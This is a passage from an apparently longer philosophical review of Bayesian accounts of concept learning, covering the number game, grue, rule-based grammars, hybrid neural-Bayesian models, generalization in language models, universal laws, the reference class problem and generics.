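The size principle holds only if the examples are a random sample of the things the word covers. Suppose instead that the learner picks numbers herself, without knowing anything about the program, and it accepts 60, 80, 10 and 30. The program would be certain to accept those numbers under either hypothesis, "multiples of ten" or "even numbers", so the likelihood ratio between the two stays at one to one instead of rising to 625 to one. Examples chosen this way can rule out a hypothesis, but they cannot favour a smaller one over a larger one that also fits. Psychologists call this weak sampling, and call sampling from the concept itself strong sampling.

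Xu and Tenenbaum used computer drawings of unfamiliar objects to test whether people generalize a word differently depending on who chooses the examples. In one condition, the experimenter pointed out three similar objects and called each one a fep. In the other, she named only the first and offered the child a sticker for finding two more. Children who wanted the sticker picked objects very like the first, so both groups saw nearly the same examples. Both children and adults applied the word to a wider range of objects when the learner had chosen the other two examples, as the Bayesian analysis predicts.

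This experiment tested only 14 adults and 24 children. Lewis and Frank repeated it five times in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*. Every attempt found a difference in the predicted direction, but only two were statistically significant. Combining these attempts with the original data gave an effect about a third as large as the one first reported for adults. The largest attempt, with 347 people after exclusions, found a somewhat bigger effect than the combined one. People seem to take account of who chose the examples, but less than the first experiment suggested.

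### Multiples of ten except 20 and 50

So far the learner has compared "multiples of ten" only with larger sets. Now consider the set of all multiples of ten except 20 and 50. It contains 60, 80, 10 and 30, so it fits the examples, and it has only eight members. The size principle therefore favours it:

(1/8)^4 / (1/10)^4 = (10/8)^4 ≈ 2.4.

If the learner gave the two hypotheses equal priors, she would end up thinking the one with exceptions 2.4 times as probable as the other. Yet someone who has seen these examples expects the program to accept 20. Since the likelihoods favor the hypothesis with exceptions, only the prior can account for this expectation.

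A learner who gives every set of numbers the same prior, to avoid favouring any hypothesis, will learn almost nothing about new cases from examples, even if she updates correctly. As Xu and Tenenbaum point out, the most probable set will always be the one that contains only the examples. Averaging over all the sets does not help her either, because a set's likelihood depends only on its size, so every number she has not seen is in the same position. After she sees 60, 80, 10 and 30, her credence that the program accepts 20 falls from 0.5 to about 0.48, and so does her credence that it accepts 57.

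Suppose she instead gives "multiples of ten" a prior a hundred times that of the version with exceptions. After the four examples, it is still about 41 times as probable. Each further example that is neither 20 nor 50 multiplies the relative probability of the version with exceptions by 1.25, so that version becomes the more probable one at the twenty-first example. That seems reasonable, because if the program accepted every multiple of ten, the chance of seeing neither number in 21 examples would be less than 1%. If she had left the version with exceptions out of her hypothesis space, no examples could have led her to it.

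The models of word learning similarly leave out a great deal. Fifteen toys can form more than 30,000 different sets, but Jenkins and colleagues note that Xu and Tenenbaum's model considers only twelve of them. The model also assumes that the learner can already tell which things fall under each of the twelve. The Bayesian update determines only how far hearing a new word applied to three Dalmatians should shift her credence from "dog" to "Dalmatian" as its meaning.

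### Green and grue

In the number game, enough examples can correct a bad prior. In 1955, Nelson Goodman described a case where they cannot. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, so it is also grue. But if all emeralds are grue, those that nobody examines before the date are blue.

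Let G be the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, and R the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue. Suppose jewellers have examined a thousand emeralds and found them all green. Both hypotheses predicted this with certainty, so both likelihoods are 1 and

P(G | evidence) / P(R | evidence) = P(G) / P(R).

Until the date arrives, no number of green emeralds can change the ratio of G's probability to R's, whether G began a hundred times as probable as R or equally probable. Both may become more probable as the evidence rules out other hypotheses.

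Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since which words need a date in their definitions depends on which words a speaker starts with. Let "bleen" apply to things examined before the date if they are blue, and to all other things if they are green. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green", as grue if examined before it and bleen if not. Goodman instead favored "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more successful predictions. Entrenchment is a fact about the history of a language, and it affects the result of conditionalization only if it affects the prior.

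Words raise the same problem. Xu and Tenenbaum mention that "dog" could refer to dogs first observed before next Monday and cats first observed later. Every dog a child has met fits this meaning. Their model avoids the problem by giving a prior of zero to every set of objects that is not a cluster in the tree.

### Whether the prior can favour natural kinds

A Bayesian can reply that a Bayesian agent may legitimately have a prior that favours green over grue. The learner who gave every set of numbers the same prior supports this reply, because she could infer almost nothing about new cases from her examples. Anyone who generalizes must favour some hypotheses over others before seeing the evidence, so it is no objection to Bayesianism that a Bayesian agent does too.

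Some of these preferences may come from earlier learning. The adults in Xu and Tenenbaum's experiments seemed to expect new words to name middle-level kinds such as "dog", but the children did not. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that people acquire this expectation by noticing which words speakers use most, and that a Bayesian model could describe this learning. The prior for a new word would then be the posterior from learning many earlier words.

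But the preference for green cannot come from the words a child has already learned. Every word a child has learned so far fits the hypothesis that words name natural kinds. It also fits the hypothesis that words name natural kinds if people learn them before Monday, and strange mixtures if they learn them later. To expect the next word to be like the earlier ones, the child must already favour the first hypothesis. However far back the learning goes, it has to begin with a preference that did not come from updating.

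The reply also leaves open whether a Bayesian agent is required to favour green or only permitted to. Someone who gave a high prior to grue and confidently expected the next decade's emeralds to be blue could be coherent and update correctly. A subjective Bayesian has to accept that this person is rational. A Bayesian who disagrees needs a further principle about which priors are reasonable, and would have to explain what makes green a better kind than grue.

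Even if the preference is legitimate, we still need to explain how the agent came to divide things up as it does. Poth (2023), in *Probabilistic Learning and Psychological Similarity*, argues that Xu and Tenenbaum's model includes no principles for dividing up the hypothesis space and no account of what gives the hypotheses their content. Poth thinks that an account of how people represent similarity could supply what is missing. That may be the right place to look, but Xu and Tenenbaum's own use of similarity does not supply it. They built the tree from the similarity ratings of students who had just done the word task, and they told the students to rate by whatever had mattered to them in that task. Whether Bayesians can take credit for such a tree is disputed, but as Lewis and Frank observe, the learner in these experiments only has to find the right label for a concept she already has.

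## Whether the structure of the hypotheses belongs to the Bayesian account

In a structured hypothesis space, a system of organized parts generates the hypotheses. Xu and Tenenbaum's tree of kinds is one such system. Another is a grammar, which combines a few simple concepts into hypotheses, much as English grammar combines words into sentences. Bayesians who use such grammars hope to explain more than they could with a ready-made list of kinds. Their critics reply that the explanation then comes from the grammar.

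### A grammar that generates rules

The best-known model of this sort is in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (2008), by Noah Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues. Noah Goodman is a cognitive scientist, not the Nelson Goodman who invented "grue". The model's learner looks for a definition of a kind. A definition consists of one or more alternatives, each of which is a list of conditions. A thing belongs to the kind if it meets all the conditions in at least one alternative.

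The main example reuses Medin and Schaffer's four-feature figures, now coded so that 0 rather than 1 is the typical value for kind A. The learner sees nine labelled figures.

| Kind A | Kind B |
|---|---|
| 0001 | 0011 |
| 0101 | 1001 |
| 0100 | 1110 |
| 0010 | 1111 |
| 1000 | |

The short rule "feature 1 is 0" sorts seven of these nine correctly, but it wrongly excludes 1000 from A and wrongly includes 0011. A longer rule, "features 1 and 3 are both 0, or features 2 and 4 are both 0", sorts all nine correctly.

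The grammar generates a rule through a series of choices. For the short rule, the choices are to add one alternative and no more, to add one condition and no more, and to pick feature 1 from the four features and 0 from the two values. The rule's prior is the probability of making all these choices.

Goodman and colleagues treat all possible probabilities for each choice as equally likely and average over them, rather than fixing the probabilities in advance. If the grammar adds another alternative with probability p, the probability that it adds exactly one and then stops is p × (1 − p). Averaged over all values of p from 0 to 1, this is 1/6. The other entries in the table are calculated in the same way.

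| Choices | Short rule | Longer rule |
|---|---|---|
| How many alternatives | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| How many conditions in each | 1/6 | 1/105 |
| Which features | 1/4 | 1/840 |
| Which values | 1/2 | 1/16 |
| Prior (product) | 1/288 | 1/16,934,400 |

The short rule therefore starts out 58,800 times as probable as the longer one. Nobody had to add a preference for simple rules, because a longer rule takes more choices and each choice lowers the rule's probability.

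The likelihood allows for examples that the learner should ignore, perhaps because someone labelled them wrongly. Each example that a rule gets wrong multiplies its likelihood by e^(−b), which is the prior probability that any given example is one to ignore. The short rule gets two wrong and the longer rule none, so

P(longer rule | examples) / P(short rule | examples) = e^(2b) / 58,800.

If b is 1, the learner expects to ignore 37% of examples, and the short rule remains about 8,000 times as probable as the longer one. The longer rule becomes more probable once b passes 5.5, when the learner expects to ignore fewer than one example in two hundred. Seeing the same nine figures six times with b at 1 has the same effect as seeing them once with b at 6. A learner who keeps practising will therefore start with the short rule and later move to the longer one.

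### How well the rules fit

With its only adjustable parameter, b, set to 1, the model accounted for 98% of the variation in how often people put each of sixteen figures in kind A, including seven they had not studied. Two older models fitted about as well, but each had at least four adjustable parameters.

The model also explains the result that additive prototype models could not. People put 0101 in A 78% of the time, but 0010 only 64% and 1000 only 61%, although those two are closer to A's prototype, 0000. The model predicts 81%, 61% and 61%. Its most probable rules use feature 1 or feature 3. 0101 has the value typical of A, 0, on both features, while 1000 has a 1 on feature 1 and 0010 has a 1 on feature 3. So a learner could show this pattern without comparing anything to a remembered figure.

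A second test used six ways of dividing eight objects into two equal groups, which Roger Shepard and colleagues had studied in 1961. People find the division easiest to learn when a single feature determines the group. They find it harder when the group depends on a combination of two features, and hardest when it depends on all three and no short rule helps. The other three divisions are about equally hard and fall between these last two. With b at 3, the model's error rates are 0% for the easiest division, then 17%, 24%, 24% and 25%, and 48% for the hardest.

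These experiments had all used few features and many examples, so Goodman and colleagues ran one with many features and few examples. They showed 47 students drawings of amoeba-like creatures with seven features. The students had at most half a minute to look at three to six members of a species and two non-members, and then classified all 128 possible creatures. Most seemed to use rules about one or two features. One student's answers agreed with the rule "feature 5 is 0" on 97% of the creatures, although this rule misclassified one of the five examples and another one-feature rule fit all five.

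Goodman and colleagues suspect that each person ends up with one rule, or a few, drawn at random in proportion to the posterior. If so, each person would resemble the learner who keeps a single grouping, and only the average over many people would match the full posterior.

Unlike a bare list of kinds, the grammar gives a rule for what makes a new figure belong to a kind, so the learner can classify the figure by checking its features against that rule. The learner does this checking when working out the likelihoods, before there is anything to conditionalize on.

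The model can only check the features it has, however. Goodman and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions depend on which simple features they put in, and compare this to the problem of green and grue. People learn a boundary along one dimension, such as length, more easily than the same boundary turned by 45 degrees, which depends on two dimensions at once. The model does too, but only because the modellers gave it the dimensions that people use. Goodman and colleagues also show how to define a poison as something that causes injury when it gets into an organism, but the modeller has to add further simple concepts to the grammar to express this, including one thing being in another and being injured.

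### Jones and Love's complaint

Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, argued that Bayesian inference wrongly gets the credit for the success of models like this. They considered the inference conceptually trivial and argued that strong assumptions often enter through the hypotheses. Modellers seldom make clear which of these assumptions are claims about the mind and which are made for convenience. They added that modellers rarely compare several Bayesian models of one task, and that many Bayesian models restate theories that psychologists already had.

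Removing "or" from the grammar shows why the hypotheses matter. A definition could then have only one list of conditions. Every feature takes both values among the five members of kind A, so any condition would exclude at least one of them, and a definition with no conditions would include everything in B as well. The learner could conditionalize perfectly on all nine figures and still never find a rule that sorts them all. The update is the same as before, so the learner fails only because of the grammar.

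The complaint about conveniences is also partly justified here, because Goodman and colleagues say they chose their grammar to keep the exposition simple and do not endorse it as the correct one. It is therefore unclear whether the model's good fits are evidence that people think in lists of alternatives. The model also tends to succeed and fail on the same data as RULEX, an earlier model in which people look for a simple rule and then memorize exceptions. Goodman and colleagues regard this as a strength, since their model explains why a sensible learner would extract such rules.

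Chater, Goodman and colleagues replied in *The imaginary fundamentalists* (2011) that nobody holds the position being criticized. They say that Bayesian cognitive scientists care a great deal about representations and algorithms, and do compare models rigorously.

The best support for this reply came later, from a large study by Steven Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman. People had to work out which objects in a series of sets were "wudsy", a made-up word whose hidden rule might be "blue or a circle" or "the largest blue object in the set". The researchers treated the grammar as a hypothesis about the mind and used the data to choose among 21 Bayesian models that allowed different logical operations. The most successful model allowed "for all", "there exists" and comparisons between objects. But it fitted people's answers only by treating about half of the labels as noise, so the right grammar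 may not have been among the 21.

Jones and Love therefore seem right about how much of the explanation the hypotheses provide, but their case that this part must go unexamined is weaker.

### Where the hypotheses get their content

Poth objects that comparing grammars can show which one predicts people best, but not what makes a hypothesis about dogs rather than something else. If "dog" stands for a set of animals, the learner would need to know what is in the set, and nobody knows every Dalmatian that has lived or will live. She also couldn't work out the size of the set by counting, as she can with multiples of ten. A grammar does not help, in Poth's view, because the modeller decides what "feature 1 is 0" means. The model does not relate this meaning to anything the learner has experienced.

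Poth suggests taking the content from what Peter Gärdenfors calls a conceptual space. In a colour space, for example, each shade is a point with a certain hue, saturation and brightness, and the distance between two points represents how different the shades look. A concept is a region of the space. The region for red is larger than the region for coral red, so the learner can compare the sizes of the two concepts without counting red things. If the region for red were ten times as large, three coral red examples of a "fep" would favour "coral red" over "red" by a thousand to one, as in the number game. The examples are in the same space as the concepts, so the model also shows how an experience of a shade bears on each hypothesis.

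This works well for colours. It is less clear how it would work for poisons, which can look like anything. Somebody also still has to choose the dimensions. A conceptual space contains many oddly shaped regions, most of which nobody would regard as concepts. Researchers in this tradition have proposed principles for picking out the natural ones, such as that a set of concepts should be informative and easy to learn. Those principles would favour some regions over others, much as the grammar's bias towards short rules favours some definitions over others.

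Thomas Griffiths, who had developed one of the models under discussion with Tenenbaum, reviewed Poth's paper, and the journal published the reports by Griffiths and Sanborn alongside it. Griffiths objected that Poth treated the model as mainly a process of updating beliefs. He wrote that the hypothesis space is "just as important" and that it generates the predictions. It specifies the concepts as sets of objects, while the prior reflects what the learner expects from past experience. Griffiths pointed out that later models generate their hypotheses from logical formulas and programs, which give each concept a meaning as well as a set of members. Shepard had already defined concepts as regions in a psychological space in 1987.

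The other reviewer, Sophia Sanborn, was more sympathetic and called the lack of attention to representation an important problem for probabilistic models. Griffiths thought the revised version was clearer. The published paper grants that the choice of hypothesis space already limits which concepts a learner can acquire, and thanks a reviewer for the point. It still maintains that the models have no mechanism for making that choice.

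### The rule or the whole model

Much of this disagreement is about the word "Bayesian". If it refers only to the update rule, then Poth and Wu are right that the account leaves out what the hypotheses are about. If it refers to the whole model, with its grammar, priors and likelihoods, then Griffiths is right that the account includes this. Both sides agree about what the model computes and that its predictions would change with different hypotheses.

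Cognitive scientists generally use "Bayesian" in the wider sense. There is nothing wrong with that, but they don't always acknowledge that in this sense, "the Bayesian account captures classification" can't be tested until the modeller says which hypotheses people have. The grammar with "or" and the grammar without it are equally Bayesian, and they make opposite predictions about whether people can learn Medin and Schaffer's kinds. When people do learn them, this supports the grammar with "or" over the one without it. It doesn't support Bayesianism in general, which was compatible with either result.

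Poth identifies a further difficulty with the wider sense. Tenenbaum and Griffiths presented their theory of generalization as neutral about what concepts are. The same calculation works whether a concept is a region in a space or a set of features, and they counted this as a virtue because it brought two rival traditions under one theory. But a theory that is neutral about what concepts are can't also explain what they are. Griffiths could fairly answer that each particular model specifies what concepts are, but then the explanation again comes from the particular model rather than the general theory.

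Some of the structure can be learned by updating, so the line between the update and the structure is not fixed. Goodman and colleagues' learner is uncertain how likely the grammar is to pick each feature, and as she sees examples she comes to expect rules about the features that have proved useful. This gives a Bayesian account of how people learn to ignore irrelevant features. But the learner adjusts only the probabilities of choices the grammar already contains, so she could not add "or" to a grammar that lacked it.

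### A network with no list of hypotheses

Both sides in this debate assume that there are hypotheses to describe. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) show in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* that a system can make nearly the same predictions without anyone writing the hypotheses into it. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, in two stages.

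In the first stage, the network learned to imitate Tenenbaum's model of the number game, in which people guess what other numbers a hidden program accepts. For each game, Lake and colleagues drew a hypothesis, such as "multiples of ten", at random from the model's prior, then drew numbers that fitted it. They gave the network a few of these numbers and trained it to predict whether the program would accept others. The network trained on 100,000 such games and was never given a posterior probability or the name of a hypothesis. On 51 new sets of examples, its predictions correlated with the Bayesian model's at 0.997.

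In the second stage, they trained the network further on people's yes-or-no answers for 178 sets of examples. They also trained another network on those answers alone, and adjusted the Bayesian model's priors and likelihoods to fit the same answers. The table compares each model with people's answers on the 51 new sets. The last column gives the root-mean-square error, which can be at most 1.

| Model | Correlation with people | Error |
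|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model as designed | 0.66 | 0.302 |
| Network trained only to imitate it | 0.65 | 0.307 |
| Network trained only on people's answers | 0.54 | 0.221 |
| Bayesian model with all its numbers tuned | 0.78 | 0.166 |
| Network trained in both stages | 0.81 | 0.153 |

The network trained in both stages did best. Most of its advantage over the original model came from fitting people's answers, since the Bayesian model improved nearly as much when it was fitted to them too. But the fitted Bayesian model had more than half a million adjustable parameters, and each hypothesis could assign any probabilities to the hundred numbers, so it kept little of the original theory except its general form.

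Whether the Bayesian stage was needed depends partly on the measure of fit. The network without that stage had the lowest correlation with people's responses, but its errors were smaller than those of the untuned Bayesian model.

Lake and colleagues also looked at where people departed from the original model. Given 66 and 78, the model assigns "multiples of six" a posterior of 0.53 and "even numbers" only 0.05. People were much more drawn to even numbers, and the fully trained network's answers reflected this. The network's answers also seemed to show some influence from "numbers ending in 6", a hypothesis that conditionalization would have eliminated because 78 does not end in 6. People may treat a number that doesn't fit as an exception, or they may respond to part of the evidence at a time. The analysis can't settle this, because it describes the network's answers using only the hypotheses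 in the original model, and people may have been following some other hypothesis.

The first stage mattered more in the "wudsy" experiment. Lake and colleagues started from the most successful of the 21 models, without the noise. On the last eight sets of objects for each concept, a network trained only to imitate this model had a correlation of 0.87 with people's answers. Further training on human answers raised the correlation only to 0.88, though it also reduced the errors. Without the Bayesian stage, the correlation was 0.57. Training on human answers also improved predictions for concepts outside that training. Its main effect was to make the network favour simpler rules. For instance, when the correct rule was "the only blue or green object in the set", some people leaned towards accepting any blue or green object, and so did the network.

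They ran a similar test with Goodman and colleagues' grammar and four of Shepard's six divisions, using data from 48 younger and 48 older adults. Training on human answers again improved the predictions. By the end of the first block of trials, people, especially the younger adults, favoured one-feature rules even more than the grammar's prior did.

### What the network shows about structure

These results count against the idea that a learner must store hypotheses as explicit rules and keep a credence for each. The imitating network has no explicit list of rules and credences, but its predictions for the number game are practically the same as those of the model it imitates. So a good fit between a structured Bayesian model and people's answers is weak evidence that people represent that structure explicitly.

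These results are not evidence that structure is unnecessary, because the network still had structure in some form, and the modellers had supplied it through the training data. The network was trained on games generated by the Bayesian model, so it learned from thousands of examples what multiples, powers and intervals look like. Its internal states also fell into groups corresponding to types of hypothesis, such as even numbers or numbers with the same last digit, although nobody had told it about these types.

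The networks that skipped the Bayesian stage failed because they had too little human data, not because no network could learn such things from people. In the number game, they had at most a few hundred sets of examples to learn from. Lake and colleagues note that modellers can train a network directly when they have a very large body of human answers. When human data were scarce, the Bayesian model provided a good starting point.

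Children do not learn by first imitating a Bayesian model and then correcting themselves against adults' answers. Lake and colleagues warn against reading their two stages as a theory of development. They suggest that such a theory would have to begin with whatever is plausibly innate and train a network on something like a child's experience, perhaps using video from cameras worn on children's heads. Their networks are therefore evidence about how well people's classifications can be predicted and whether this requires an explicit list of hypotheses, but not about how a person acquires the concept of an even number.

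### Language models

An ordinary language model may come to predict like a Bayesian even though nobody trains it to imitate one. In 2022 Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed that a language model given a few examples in its prompt in effect infers the hidden topic or task they share. They proved a version of this for artificial text produced by a known random process. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra have since trained small transformers on tasks simple enough for the exact posterior to be calculated, and the networks came very close to it. In such tests the researchers choose the possible hypotheses, so the results are about prediction within a given hypothesis space.

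Predicting people's answers may require even less. Lake and colleagues discuss Centaur, a language model that its developers tuned on data from many psychological experiments. Critics have argued that Centaur relies on patterns in a participant's earlier responses, which are included in its prompt, without really doing the task. Lake and colleagues avoided this problem in the number game by giving their network only the examples that the participant saw.

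Language models showed a more telling weakness when they had to use what they had learned in a new way. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts, such as that a certain person had composed a certain piece of music. The models could answer questions that put the composer's name first, but when asked who composed the piece, they did no better than if they had never seen the fact. A coherent agent could not have this problem, because "A is the composer of B" and "the composer of B is A" are true in exactly the same possibilities, as are "triangular" and "trilateral".

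The same models could usually reverse a fact given in the prompt. In 2025 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found that models generally drew such inferences more flexibly from material in the prompt than from material they had been trained on. This suggests that the models could make the inference but did not retrieve the fact when questioned in the reverse direction. They had learned the information but could not use it wherever it applied, much as Wu's system had the information that the labels were flipped but still followed them.

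## Applying a general rule to a particular case

How much we can infer about a particular case from a general rule depends on the kind of rule. Suppose a birdwatcher hears a raven she can't see and wonders what colour it is. She may have learned that all ravens are black (a universal statement), that 90% of ravens are black (a statistical statement), or only that ravens are black (what linguists call a generic).

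If she is certain of the universal statement, her credence that the hidden raven is black must be 1, and a single white raven would prove the statement false. The statistical statement supports a credence of 0.9, provided she knows nothing else that bears on this bird's colour, and it is compatible with up to a tenth of ravens being white. The generic gives her a reason to expect a black bird but no specific credence, and she can still accept it after seeing an albino.

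### A rule and its instances

The physicist E. T. Jaynes presented probability theory as an extension of logic. In *Probability theory does not extend logic*, an essay on the website Meaningness, the former AI researcher David Chapman objects that it extends only propositional logic, which deals with "and", "or" and "not". Propositional logic treats each statement as a unit with no parts. Chapman uses the standard example, in which (a) all men are mortal and (b) Socrates is a man, so (c) Socrates is mortal. If a, b and c are just three letters, the axioms of probability allow someone to give a credence of 1 to both a and b and 0 to c. To see the mistake, a reasoner needs predicate logic, which represents the rule as "for every x, if x is a man, then x is mortal" and lets her substitute Socrates for x, a step logicians call instantiation.

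Kevin Van Horn, who works in Bayesian data analysis, defended Jaynes in *Probability Theory Does Not Extend Logic?* (2017), but granted that probability theory does not extend predicate logic. In his view, people use predicate logic to build models and probability to reason about evidence. His later essay, *Why Not Extend Predicate Logic?*, argues that this is enough, because "for all" is just a long "and" when there are finitely many things and each has a name. Suppose a wood contains three ravens, Ada, Ben and Cal. Each is either black or not, which makes eight possibilities, and "all the ravens are black" is true in only one of them. If a birdwatcher conditionalizes on this statement, she rules out the other seven, and her credence that Ben is black becomes 1.

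This works, but someone has to list the particulars first. A child who learns that all ravens are black cannot list every raven, and the rule is most useful to her for ravens she has never heard of. She could add an entry for "the next raven I see", but she would then have to recognize that bird as a raven, and Kant argued that rules alone cannot supply that ability.

Another reply to Chapman, *Probability Does Extend Logic*, is less conciliatory and treats the objections as mostly about notation and the ambiguity of English. One of Chapman's examples gives this some support. Suppose a biologist believes that every vertebrate has exactly one father. After DNA tests on a vertebrate called Edward, she has a credence of 0.99 that Arthur is his father, 0.99 that Harold is, and 0.01 that Arthur and Harold are the same animal. Chapman thinks that probability theory cannot determine how this should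 affect her belief in the rule. But the probability that Arthur is not the father, Harold is not the father, or the two are the same animal is at most 0.03, so her credence that Edward has two fathers must be at least 0.97, and her credence in the rule at most 0.03.

The arithmetic is ordinary probability. The biologist needs predicate logic only to establish that Edward's having two fathers contradicts the rule. If she treats propositions as sets of possibilities, the contradiction is already built in, because the set for the rule contains no possibility in which Edward has two fathers. So the Bayesian can represent the link between a rule and its instances, but, as with the even numbers on a die, the link comes from how someone defined the sets.

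### Probabilities for "all"

Logicians have also built systems that combine probabilities with quantifiers such as "all" and "some". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) distinguishes two kinds of probability in these systems. One is the proportion of things that have some property, as in Fahiem Bacchus's example "More than 75% of all birds fly". The other concerns how things might be, as in Joseph Halpern's example of the probability that a particular bird, Tweety, flies. Suppose a vase holds four black marbles and four white ones, and someone adds a ninth without showing its colour. The proportion of black marbles is either 5/9 or 4/9, while an observer's credence that the ninth marble is black may be 1/2.

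Chapman wrote that nobody had a general account of formulas that mix quantifiers and probabilities freely. Halpern's system gives many such formulas a definite meaning by specifying in which possible worlds they are true. Working out what follows from them is harder, because in general no mechanical procedure can decide which formulas of these logics are valid.

In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman proposed a condition that ties the probability of a universal statement to the probabilities of its instances:

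P(all swans are white) = the limit of P(the first n swans are white) as n grows.

*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) extends Gaifman's condition to a richer logic, in which functions can take other functions as arguments. The condition seems natural because someone who knew the colour of every swan would have nothing left to learn about whether all swans are white. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove that in any language that includes arithmetic, as the language of science does, an agent who satisfied the condition would have to give a credence of 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood. No computer program could calculate such an agent's credences, because Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can pick out exactly the truths.

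Mercier and colleagues then drop the condition and require certainty only about what follows from the usual axioms. A program can now approach the right credences through successive guesses, but nobody can tell how close any guess is. A real reasoner therefore cannot be fully coherent about every general claim she might consider, even if she always updates correctly.

### How a law can end up with no probability

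Suppose the birdwatcher has no idea what proportion of ravens are black, and treats every proportion θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the proportion is θ, the probability that n ravens in a row are black is θ^n. The average of θ^n over all values of θ is 1/(n + 1). After n black ravens, her credence that the next m will all be black is therefore

P(next m black | n black) = [1/(n + m + 1)] / [1/(n + 1)] = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

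After seeing ten black ravens, she has a credence of 11/12, or about 0.92, that the next one will be black. Her credence that the next hundred will all be black is only 11/111, or about 0.1. For the next million it is about 0.00001, and for an endless series it is 0. "All ravens are black" cannot be more probable than any of the finite series it entails, so her credence in it must be 0 whether or not Gaifman's condition holds. Her credence in the law was also 0 before she saw any ravens, and conditionalization can never raise a credence of 0.

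Even though the number of ravens is finite, the probability that all of them are black remains low, as the figure for the next million shows. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, whose inductive logic had the same consequence, replied that people do not need confidence in universal laws. An engineer who relies on a law of physics to build a bridge has to trust that the law will hold for that bridge, not for every object in the universe.

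Carnap's reply is reasonable as advice to engineers, but it leaves the birdwatcher in an odd position. Each black raven she sees makes her more confident that the next will be black, yet she remains certain that not all ravens are black. This resembles Wu's contrast between expecting a burn and judging that fire burns. In her case, though, the gap comes from her prior, and a different prior would close it.

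In the 1960s the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed priors of this kind. Hintikka divided the initial credence among statements about which sorts of thing exist, such as "there are black ravens and no others", and only then spread it over proportions. In a simplified version, the birdwatcher gives a credence of 0.1 to the law that all ravens are black and spreads the other 0.9 evenly over the proportions. Ten black ravens are certain if the law is true and have a probability of 1/11 otherwise, so

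P(law | 10 black) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/11) = 0.55.

After a hundred black ravens her credence in the law is 0.92, and a single white one reduces it to 0.

Hintikka's remedy requires the agent to treat a proportion of exactly 100% quite differently from 99.9999% before she has any evidence. She must also decide how differently. Hintikka's system has an adjustable number that controls how quickly she comes to trust laws, and at one extreme laws have zero probability again, as they did for Carnap. Finally, she must decide which laws get positive prior probability. If her language contains Nelson Goodman's word "grue", she could give "all emeralds are grue" as high a prior probability as "all emeralds are green". She can therefore learn a law by updating, but only if it is about kinds that her prior already singles out.

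### From a rate to a single case

If 90% of ravens are black and this bird is a raven, a credence of 0.9 that it is black seems right. Philosophers call this step direct inference. But everything belongs to many kinds, and the rates in those kinds can differ, which creates the reference class problem.

Suppose Anna, who is 74 and exercises every day, needs an operation. Her surgeon looks up complication rates and finds these figures from separate studies.

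| Kind of patient | Patients studied | Complications | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
| Over 70 | 2,000 | 240 | 12% |
| Exercise daily | 1,500 | 30 | 2% |
| Over 70 and exercise daily | 4 | 1 | 25% |

A common rule, which goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class for which there are adequate data. Under this rule, the surgeon should ignore the figure for all patients, since she has good data on narrower classes. She should also ignore the 25%, because one complication in four patients is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 80%. But the 12% and 2% figures both remain, and neither comes from a narrower class than the other. Reichenbach thought the only option in such a case was to gather more data on patients who belong to both classes.

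In *On the preference for more specific reference classes*, Thorn (2017) considers the choice between precise data about a broad class and imprecise data about a narrower one. Thorn argues that people can often use the broad class's rate to estimate the narrower one's, and then rely on that estimate. This would help if the surgeon had only the 12% figure. With two broad classes whose rates differ, she also needs a way to combine the rates.

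Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem arises not only for frequentists, who define probability as the rate at which something happens in a class, but also for the other main interpretations of probability. If probability is a physical tendency, for instance, Anna's operation has one tendency to go wrong as an operation on a person over 70 and another as an operation on someone who exercises. Some versions of these interpretations avoid the problem. For example, a subjectivist who requires only coherence can let the surgeon have any credence she likes. But Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories, because they leave it unclear why anyone should rely on such a probability when making a decision.

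A Bayesian can reply that the surgeon doesn't have to choose a class. She should condition on everything she knows about Anna, and given her prior, there is only one answer. For example, suppose she thinks that age and exercise are independent of each other, both among patients who have complications and among those who don't. She can then combine the rates by converting them to odds:

odds = (0.12/0.88) × (0.02/0.98) / (0.05/0.95) ≈ 0.053,

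which is a probability of about 5%. If she thinks instead that exercise protects only younger patients, her answer is 12%.

The reply is correct, and it improves on picking one class and ignoring the other. But the surgeon also knows Anna's height, street and favourite composer, and no other patient shares all of these. She can learn about Anna from other patients only if her prior already treats most of what she knows about Anna as irrelevant. She now has to decide which differences between Anna and other patients matter, rather than which class Anna belongs to. Data can help with this too, but only for differences she has thought of and does not already dismiss.

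### Generics and their exceptions

Generics seem to correspond even less to any rate. People accept "robins lay eggs" but not "robins are female", although only the females lay eggs. They also accept "mosquitoes carry malaria", although very few mosquitoes do. And "US Supreme Court justices have even social security numbers" would still sound wrong if all nine happened to have them.

Some philosophers and psychologists conclude that generics are not about how many members of a kind have a property. Tessler and Goodman (2016), in *The Language of Generalization*, argue that they are, but that the required share is vague, as the height required to be "tall" is. Their Goodman is Noah Goodman, who also worked on the grammar of rules. In their model, a generic is true if the share p of the kind that has the property exceeds some threshold. The listener does not know the threshold and treats every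 value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A share of p exceeds the threshold with probability p, so after hearing the generic,

P(p | generic) = p × P(p) / m.

The prior P(p) reflects how common the property is in other kinds, and m is its average share across them.

A speaker who knows the true share then decides whether to say the generic or stay silent, depending on which would leave the listener with more credence in that share. The probability that she says it works out as

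P(say it) = p^λ / (p^λ + m^λ),

where λ controls how consistently she picks the better option. What matters is therefore how the share in this kind compares with the average. The table uses invented averages and sets λ at 2.5, close to the value that best fitted people's answers.

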